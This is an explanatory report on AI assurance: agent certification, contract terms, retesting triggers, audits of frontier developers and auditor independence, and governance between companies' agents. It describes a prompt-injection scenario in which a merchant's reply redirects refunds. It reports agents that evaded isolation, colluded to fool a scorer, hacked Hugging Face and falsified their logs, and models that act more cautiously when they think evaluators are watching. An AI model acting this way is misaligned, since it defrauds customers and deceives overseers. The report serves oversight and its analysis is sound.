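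In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model scheme is the closest to the bank's needs, but a model becomes a dispute agent only when the supplier adds instructions, tools and permissions. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. AIUC has an interest in making this argument because it sells assessments of whole agents, but the argument is sound.

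### Who does the work behind AIUC-1

AIUC first helps the supplier fix gaps in its policies, practices and technical set-up, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. AIUC then attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents and looks for invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An audit firm examines the remaining evidence. BSI, one of these firms, says it audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter.

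Quarterly retesting is better than annual testing, but a faulty update could still go undetected for three months. The bank's agent makes about 207,000 decisions a quarter. If an update the day after a retest raised the error rate to 1 in 1,000, the agent would make about 200 wrongful settlements before the next retest. If that retest used 900 ordinary disputes, it would have a 41% chance of finding no mistakes.

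On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch should come in early 2027. If the joint product keeps AIUC-1's division of labour, accountants will examine the controls, while AIUC tests the agent and retests it each quarter. An accountant's signature on the report would then not mean that an accountant had tested the agent, so a buyer should confirm who does the testing. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Once the revision takes effect, two suppliers' SOC 2 reports may follow different criteria.

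AIUC combines several roles that other schemes separate. Zeltser points out that it writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also tests agents that its own staff have helped to improve. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The supplier also chooses its own auditor, as it does under SOC 2, which could reward lenient auditors. In the Journal of Accountancy's *February 2026* (2026) issue, accountants warned that the push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC services may damage quality and objectivity.

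AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because their insurance business would lose when certified agents fail. This incentive is weaker if other insurers back the policies AIUC sells, because AIUC then bears less of each loss. It also applies only to harms that lead to claims. A fraud that drains $3 million from the bank would produce a claim, but a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal would not. The insurance therefore gives AIUC much more reason to test payment limits carefully than to test whether the agent treats customers fairly.

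### Reading a certificate

Most of what a buyer needs is in the report behind the certificate. For the dispute agent, an illustrative report might contain the following.

| Item | In the supplier's report | What the bank should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Dispute Agent 3.2 | The supplier now sells 3.4, which runs on a newer model |
| Scope | Complaints in English; tools for reading the ledger and carriers' records and for refunding a card | This matches the bank's plans |
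| Exclusions | Photographs; messages from other companies' agents | The bank's agent exchanges evidence with merchants' agents |
| Date | Audit in May, latest retest in August | The November retest is missing |
| Assessor | AIUC for the tests, an accredited firm for the audit | The supplier chose the audit firm |
| Left to the customer | Refund limits; removing access for staff who leave | Nobody at the bank is responsible for staff access |

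This certificate is genuine, but it covers an older version of the agent and leaves out one of the agent's main activities. The bank should ask for test results on version 3.4 and run its own tests of the exchanges with merchants' agents. It also has to put someone in charge of staff access, because the supplier would still have met every requirement in the report if a former clerk logged in and changed the agent's instructions.

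Suppliers have a good deal of freedom to choose what is assessed. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. KPMG's certificate covers its aIQ Capture platform, so a client that uses another of the firm's AI tools can't rely on it. A SOC 2 report may leave out the supplier's own suppliers, including the developer of the underlying language model. Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the safety and society sections of AIUC-1, where documents alone can satisfy requirements that call for judgement.

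The number of tests varies too. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI for auditors, describes certification as involving thousands of adversarial scenarios. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests of KPMG's platform found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even 900 ordinary cases without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 300, about 33 times the bank's target. Many of these tests were also deliberate attacks, which can't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use.

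Several certificates may provide less evidence than they seem to if they cover the same controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, tells suppliers that ISO 42001 gives them a head start on AIUC-1 because the two frameworks share controls on governance and data security. The overlap saves the supplier work, but the bank shouldn't count the shared controls twice.

AIUC recommends that an assurance record also list open findings, the conditions of approval, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The bank should insist on seeing the open findings, because a supplier is unlikely to volunteer them.

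### Evidence from a part built elsewhere

Safety engineers often buy components from makers who don't know where customers will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The maker of a brake sensor, for example, writes down what it assumes about the car, such as the temperature range and how quickly the brakes must respond, and develops and tests the sensor on those assumptions. The car maker checks each assumption against the actual car. If all of them hold, it can reuse the sensor maker's evidence. If one fails, it has to change the car, have the sensor changed or gather new evidence.

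The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 without rechecking an assumption about horizontal speed. The software stored a value related to that speed in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path never produced a larger number, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was accurate, but it was only evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's flight path.

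The dispute agent's supplier could provide a similar list. Suppose the list includes the assumption that every entry in a bank's ledger is a completed charge. The bank finds that its ledger also records the temporary holds that hotels place on a card before the final bill. The agent might see two entries for one stay and refund one as a duplicate. The bank can filter out the holds before the agent reads the ledger, then test hotel disputes again. It doesn't have to repeat the supplier's tests on missing parcels, because those disputes don't involve holds.

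A learned component also depends on assumptions that its maker never noticed. If nearly every receipt in the training data put the month before the day, the agent may misread receipts that put the day first, and no engineer would have known to list the date format as an assumption. The supplier's list can therefore reduce how much testing the bank has to do, but the bank still needs to do some of its own.

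### One new payment tool

Some customers have closed the card they paid with, so the bank gives the agent a second tool that can send refunds by instant transfer to any bank account. The supplier has changed nothing, and its certificate hasn't expired. But AIUC tested the agent when it could only refund the original card, so a merchant's employee who tricked it couldn't collect the money. With the new tool, the employee could hide instructions in the merchant's reply that get the agent to send the refund to their own account, and the bank might never recover it.

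| Evidence | After the bank adds the transfer tool |
|---|---|
| Error rate on past disputes | Probably still valid, but the agent has new instructions, so the bank should rerun a sample |
| Attacks meant to make the agent misuse its tools | None involved transfers |
| $1 million daily refund limit | Covers only card refunds until the bank extends it |
| Drill in which staff stop a staged fraud | Needs repeating, because transfers are harder to reverse |
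| Supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report | Still valid, but they never covered the bank's tools |

The certificate is therefore still formally valid, but the bank can no longer rely on it. AIUC lists changes to tools and transaction authority among those that should lead to reassessment. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment where the institution can show which parts the change did not affect. In a hypothetical example close to the bank's case, an independent tester tries to make an agent attempt an unauthorised refund or pick the wrong payment tool. A report records the pass mark, the findings, any repairs and the retest, and the institution then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

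The bank can reduce retesting by restricting the tool. If the tool accepts only accounts that the customer registered before the purchase, hidden instructions can't send the money to a stranger. If both tools share one daily limit, the bank's claim that no flaw can cost more than $3 million in refunds holds again once staff have repeated the drill.

### Contract terms that keep the evidence valid

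The bank controls its own tools but not the agent, which the supplier controls. The evidence AIUC would expect for a high-risk use includes audit rights, notice of changes, and continuity and exit arrangements. The terms for the dispute agent might look like this, though the periods are only illustrative.

| Term | What the bank might require |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of any change to the model, instructions, safety settings or hosting |
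| Pinned version | The version the bank tested stays available for 12 months |
| Regression tests | The supplier repeats an agreed set of tests on every update and shares all the results |
| Logs | The bank can get every input, tool call, permission and result for each dispute |
| Incident notice | 24 hours' notice of serious failures, including those at other customers |
| Audit rights | The bank, or an assessor it appoints, can inspect the supplier's records and test the agent |
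| Exit | Six months of continued service, and a usable copy of the bank's records |
| Liability | The supplier pays for losses caused by changes it didn't announce, and for other failures up to a cap |

The supplier may not be able to promise all of this. If it rents its language model from another company that gives 14 days' notice before retiring old versions, it can't honestly offer the bank 30 days' notice or a version pinned for a year. The bank should ask to see the relevant terms of the supplier's contract with that company before signing its own.

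Pinning a version also preserves its weaknesses. If attackers find wording that gets the agent to grant improper refunds, the bank will want a fix the same day, not after a month's notice. The contract could allow emergency updates, provided that clerks approve the agent's refunds until the bank has tested the new version.

The bank can test an update without deciding every old dispute again. Suppose the current version made three mistakes on the bank's 77,500 test disputes, and the update changes 20 of its answers. At most three of the changes can be corrections, so at least 17 are new mistakes. That is more than 2 in 10,000, over twice the target, so the bank can reject the update without having clerks read any of the cases. If the update changes only four answers, clerks can read all four cases. The bank should keep adding recent disputes to the test, because a supplier that sees its results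 after every update will gradually tune the agent to the old ones.

Audits take up a lot of a supplier's time. If 100 banks each sent auditors for a week every year, the supplier would always have one or two teams in its offices. The consultation report that AIUC commented on mentions pooled audits, in which several institutions share one assessor. A pooled audit can cover the supplier's records and staff, but each bank still has to test the agent with its own tools.

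Liability terms are often weaker than they look because software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay at a year's fees. If the bank pays $2 million a year and loses $3 million to a fraud before staff stop it, the cap leaves the bank with at least $1 million of the loss. A higher cap helps only if the supplier can pay, so the bank should ask about the supplier's insurance.

### Insurance

A supplier's ordinary insurance may not cover its AI agent. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. It covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). The gap is growing as insurers adopt exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American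 insurers. The bank should read the supplier's policy, including its exclusions, rather than rely on proof that a policy exists.

Insurers could also reward good suppliers with lower premiums. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $60,000 a year in claims on a typical uncertified agent and $40,000 on a certified one. It could charge the certified supplier $20,000 less, which would cover part of the cost of certification. But the insurer needs several years of claims from many agents to know whether those figures are right, and by then the agents will have changed.

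At a workshop on AI assurance in Glasgow, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as the most promising way to increase demand for outside assurance. Fewer chose promoting insurance. Pratt suggests this may be because people understand insurance less well or think it less effective.

### When to retest, suspend or withdraw

The bank should write down what will trigger a response before it launches the agent, because its managers will be reluctant to stop a system that saves money. It should retest the agent after some changes even if nothing has gone wrong. AIUC lists changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, hosting, customers and scale, as well as new threats and near misses. Several of these can happen without the supplier doing anything. If the bank bought a smaller bank and gained 200,000 customers who mostly write in Spanish, their disputes would be outside the agent's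 operating domain until the bank had tested the agent on them and extended the domain.

Other triggers come from monitoring. The senior clerks' 1% sample contains about 2,075 decisions a quarter. An agent that just meets the target error rate would produce two or more wrongful settlements in that sample in about 2% of quarters, while an agent with ten times that rate would do so in about 61%. Two wrongful settlements in a quarter are therefore a reasonable trigger for suspension. A single payment beyond the agent's authority should also be enough, since it means the payment rules have failed.

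Suspension needn't stop all the work. The bank could have clerks approve each decision while it investigates, though this would take about 40 clerks. It could also return to the previous version if an update introduced the fault, which is another reason to keep that version available. The bank should withdraw the agent if the supplier can't find the cause, refuses an audit, or retires the tested version before its replacement has passed.

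Certificates and audit reports can be slow to reflect a supplier's problems. A certifier can suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if the supplier seriously breaches the standard or blocks a follow-up audit. Nobody can suspend a SOC 2 report, because it describes a past period, and customers may not learn of a failed control until the next report a year later. The contract should require the supplier to tell the bank within days of failing a retest or losing a certificate.

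Few companies pay outsiders to watch for such problems. Pratt reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service, and 52% of the workshop's attendees named low demand for assurance as one of the field's biggest gaps.

### Uptake and performance

Certification of agents is spreading among suppliers that sell to large companies. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the companies certified against AIUC-1. In November 2026, BlackLine said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG also says that AIUC's consortium has more than 250 security leaders as members, while the audit firm Schellman had earlier announced a figure of more than 60. Members help shape the standard, but joining doesn't mean that their companies have certified anything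 or require certification from suppliers.

These figures measure uptake, and KPMG's results come from tests done before certification, so the bank cannot use either to judge whether certified agents make fewer mistakes when customers use them. To find out, a researcher would need error rates from certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so there has been little time to collect such data. Even if certified agents did make fewer mistakes, certification might not be the cause, because careful suppliers may be more likely to seek it. Comparing the same suppliers' error rates before and after certification would help separate the two explanations.

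The bank could test its own candidates by running the same 77,500 disputes through a certified agent and an uncertified one. If the contracts are equally good, it could choose the agent that makes fewer mistakes. A certificate would still help the bank decide which suppliers to invite and judge their internal practices, which its test can't reveal.

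## Auditing the companies that build frontier models

The supplier of the bank's dispute agent rents its language model from one of the few companies that develop frontier models. The bank can test the agent on as many disputes as it likes and still learn little about the developer. The bank can't find out whether thieves have copied the model, or whether the developer ran a safety test five times and published only the best result.

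Part of the model's behaviour is hidden from the bank too. Suppose the agent refuses when a tester asks it to forge a receipt. The model may be unable to forge one, or the developer may have added a filter that blocked the answer. If it was a filter, a fraudster who gets past it will get the receipt. The bank sees the same refusal either way. An auditor inside the developer can switch the filter off and ask again, read reasoning that customers never see, and ask the engineers why they added the filter.

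### What an audit should cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders with deep access to non-public information should verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against standards. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure them, so they have an interest in more auditing. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

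- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of customers' data or of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).
- Harm that emerges from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or help with self-harm.

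Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list missed only incidents that didn't involve a frontier system or didn't cause very significant harm. A wrongly refused $40 refund would be too small to count, so an audit of the developer can't replace the bank's own tests.

The audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms.

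| Abstraction error | What the auditor might examine | What the auditor might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The public chatbot | An internal model with wider permissions |
| Configuration drift | The model with last month's filters | A filter that engineers have since relaxed |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat | The same model in an agent that works through many small steps |
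| Boundary mismatch | Security of the service that customers use | Poorly protected storage for the model's weights |

Auditors look at a developer's computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can expose work that the developer didn't mention. If its declared projects account for only 70% of the computing it did in a month, the auditor should ask about the other 30%. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object. Two developers may have the same written release policy, and auditors may need interviews to discover that one routinely waives it.

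### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues assign audits an AI Assurance Level (AAL) based on how much the auditors check for themselves. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors take on trust | A possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the ability to turn filters off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
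| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety decisions, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
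| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, chips and buildings, open to several separate audit teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | The company kept to its restrictions even if it was trying to evade them |

AAL-1 is the highest level that audits currently reach. In an early example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Auditors at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They wouldn't find a model that the company chose not to mention. Their conclusions go out of date quickly and apply to little beyond the system they tested.

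At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which can reveal that it published only favourable results, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Sampling is the main weakness. If one of a developer's 50 internal models has dangerous permissions, auditors who pick ten at random have an 80% chance of missing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year, if developers and auditors first agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

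AAL-3 would give auditors the authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them. These audits should expose most concealment, but a developer could still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to catch such tampering by having inspectors arrive at short notice and take sample chips apart. Brundage and colleagues think countries may need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Neither level is feasible yet. They guessed that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments started soon.

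### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can be a separate company and still have good reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on an audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may fear that it will lose future work or access if its report is harsh. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor would struggle to keep every client below those thresholds.

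*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much such incentives matter in a randomised trial of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. Auditors already had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

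The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

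Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

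Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety, because a second engineer can sample the same pipe, whereas two honest teams that attack the same model may find different weaknesses. The trial is still a strong warning for AI. Gujarat's auditors were certified and could lose their certification, which had not kept them honest, and lawmakers are now adopting the same safeguards for AI auditors. A public body could copy the successful version by charging developers a levy, using the money to pay auditors it assigns, and having another team repeat a random fifth of their tests.

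The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating oversight to the company being overseen. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work, partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, just as AI developers know their own models best. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must do rigorous technical work of their own instead of relying on a company's assurances. AAL-1 is weak by that standard because it relies heavily on those assurances.

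In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other services. Enron, which had hidden its debts, collapsed the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon after. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Andersen's fate as evidence that auditors stake their reputations on their work, but that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

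Congress responded in 2002 by creating an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out, as Duflo and colleagues note. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They admit that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay AI auditors.

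### METR's investigation at OpenAI

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Developers may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's terms, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), let evaluators publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model, but require the company's approval to publish what they learned before release.

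METR got much closer access in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Hugging Face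 could have detected the break-in from its own records, but OpenAI held the messages and reasoning that contained evidence of the motive.

The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent's logs are accurate, and neither can a bank that keeps such logs for its examiner.

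OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation:

- **Scope.** OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July. The activity that led to the break-in began in May, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. METR didn't examine OpenAI's remedies either.
- **Money.** METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI model credits. That is as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost.
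- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

METR used AI to read most of the records because there were too many for three people. METR says these AI readers are often unreliable, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the model used to read the records came from the same family as some of the attackers. Related models may overlook the same things, so checking a sample with another developer's model would have strengthened the analysis.

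METR admits that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A critic in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that the investigation wasn't truly independent because METR's future access and free credits depend on OpenAI's goodwill. METR does depend on OpenAI in this way, but it still published findings that embarrassed the company, and OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps. The more serious concern is that OpenAI placed some subjects out of scope, so METR could offer no findings on them.

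METR has since called for AI companies to log incidents in which agents clearly defy their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies that agreed to this in advance would have less freedom to decide after an incident whether anyone should investigate.

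### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

An evaluation improves safety only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations published since March 2023. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

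These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the risks, because a developer may fix a weakness quietly or without crediting whoever found it. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. But a buyer who reads about a weakness usually can't find out whether it still exists. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding within a fixed period, and letting the evaluator retest the fix, would solve that problem more directly than commissioning more evaluations.

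### New rules for assessors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also work out procedures for suspending assessors over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire an assessor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

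*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a voluntary framework. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission and two tiers of standards, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it. Without those tiers, the law has no obvious way to distinguish AAL-1 audits from AAL-2 audits.

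AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a tester whom the bank hires to count wrongful refunds would probably not have to register. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and they can't punish employees for whistleblowing. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

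Neither California law changes who chooses or pays the auditor. Both laws resemble the audit system that failed in Gujarat more than the one that worked there, although California could still add random rechecks when it writes its criteria.

Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Its law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

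*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers both state and federal bills on outside assessment, and whether to license evaluators also matters for the federal ones. Licensing would let the government exclude evaluators who are incompetent or too close to developers, but it could also keep out capable newcomers when there are already few evaluators. It is also unclear what a licensing exam would test. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Licensing makes the most sense if the authority also repeats some of each evaluator's work, which would give it evidence for revoking a licence.

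Britain has concentrated on building a market for AI assurance. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the field in 2024, contributing about £1.01 billion to the economy, and predicted that this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fell. Outside assessors are a fairly small part of the market, and probably few of them could audit a frontier developer. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its plans now depend on its successor.

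### Weighing the objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large developers. If 1,000 companies that use a model relied on one $1 million AAL-2 audit, it would cost the equivalent of $1,000 per company, far less than any of them would spend to investigate the developer alone. Voluntary auditing puts careful developers at a cost disadvantage to careless rivals that skip it, which is an argument for a requirement like the one in Illinois. Public oversight also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the state's scheme.

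Confidentiality is harder because an auditor that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a thief stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed its systems while a fault left some sensitive model data reachable in principle, though METR believes nobody accessed the data. Its SOC 2 report was only a Type 1, which covers the design of its controls.

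Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises, as OpenAI largely did with METR, or by splitting an audit so that no single team sees everything. Auditors can also run tests in a sealed computing environment that hides the model from them and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues for common rules on secure access. Secrecy therefore gives developers good reason to control how auditors work but little reason to refuse them access, especially since thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier developers.

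Experts are scarce, and money alone can't produce them quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for narrow tasks, including people who recently left a developer. Many of those people own shares in their former employers, so the lead auditor would have to disclose the shareholdings and exclude these specialists from the final judgement.

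Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, but he warns in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating auditors between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the developer works.

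The most serious objection is that a favourable AAL-1 report may lead buyers to think a developer is safe, when the auditors have only failed to find a problem in one system over a few weeks. The model may also behave differently for auditors. In August, the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as Krywko reports.

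Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level and assumptions, and to lapse when an assumption stops being true. This would help a careful reader, but a supplier can still just write "audited" in its brochure. The bank should therefore ask its supplier which version of the model the auditors examined, at what assurance level, who chose and paid them, what the developer removed from the report, and how it responded to each finding. If the supplier can't find out, the bank should treat the model as unaudited and rely more on its payment limits, which don't depend on how the developer behaves.

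## When AI agents of different companies deal with each other

A bank can read its own dispute agent's logs, narrow the agent's permissions and switch it off, but it can't do any of this to a merchant's agent, which runs on another company's computers. If the two agents agree on a wrong refund, each company's log covers only its own half of the conversation. Switching off the bank's agent afterwards won't recover money the customer has already spent.

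*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts multi-agent systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. Under singular governance, one company controls every agent. Under federated governance, several companies accept common rules and share some infrastructure. In open environments, nobody sets rules for everyone, so it is safest to assume that any stranger's agent may be hostile.

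The bank's dealings with merchants are federated, because every merchant that takes cards has accepted a card network's rules. Its dealings with customers may not be, because a customer can now have a personal agent write the complaint, and that agent hasn't accepted any such rules. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can enter a riskier setting this way without deciding to.

### One dispute, step by step

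A customer tells their bank that a $180 coat never arrived, and the shop uses its own AI agent to answer disputes. The bank's software must first establish whom that agent works for. The agent presents a credential that links its public key to the shop and is signed by an organisation the bank trusts, such as the shop's own bank. The bank's software sends a random number, and the agent returns it signed with the matching private key. A fraudster who replayed an old exchange would fail, because the number is new each time.

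NIST argues that every agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. If a shop's agent shared a login with three employees, nobody could later show which of the four had conceded a claim. But verifying an agent's identity does not show that its judgement is good. An agent that misreads half its delivery records would still pass the check, as would someone using a stolen key.

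The bank also needs proof that the shop lets its agent settle claims. Inside the shop, the agent uses scoped tokens, which are temporary passes that each allow a few specific actions, such as reading the delivery record for one order. For outsiders, the shop can issue a signed mandate, a statement of the agent's authority that anyone with the shop's public key can check. The mandate might contain the following.

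| Field | The shop's mandate |
|---|---|
| Agent | The holder of a stated public key |
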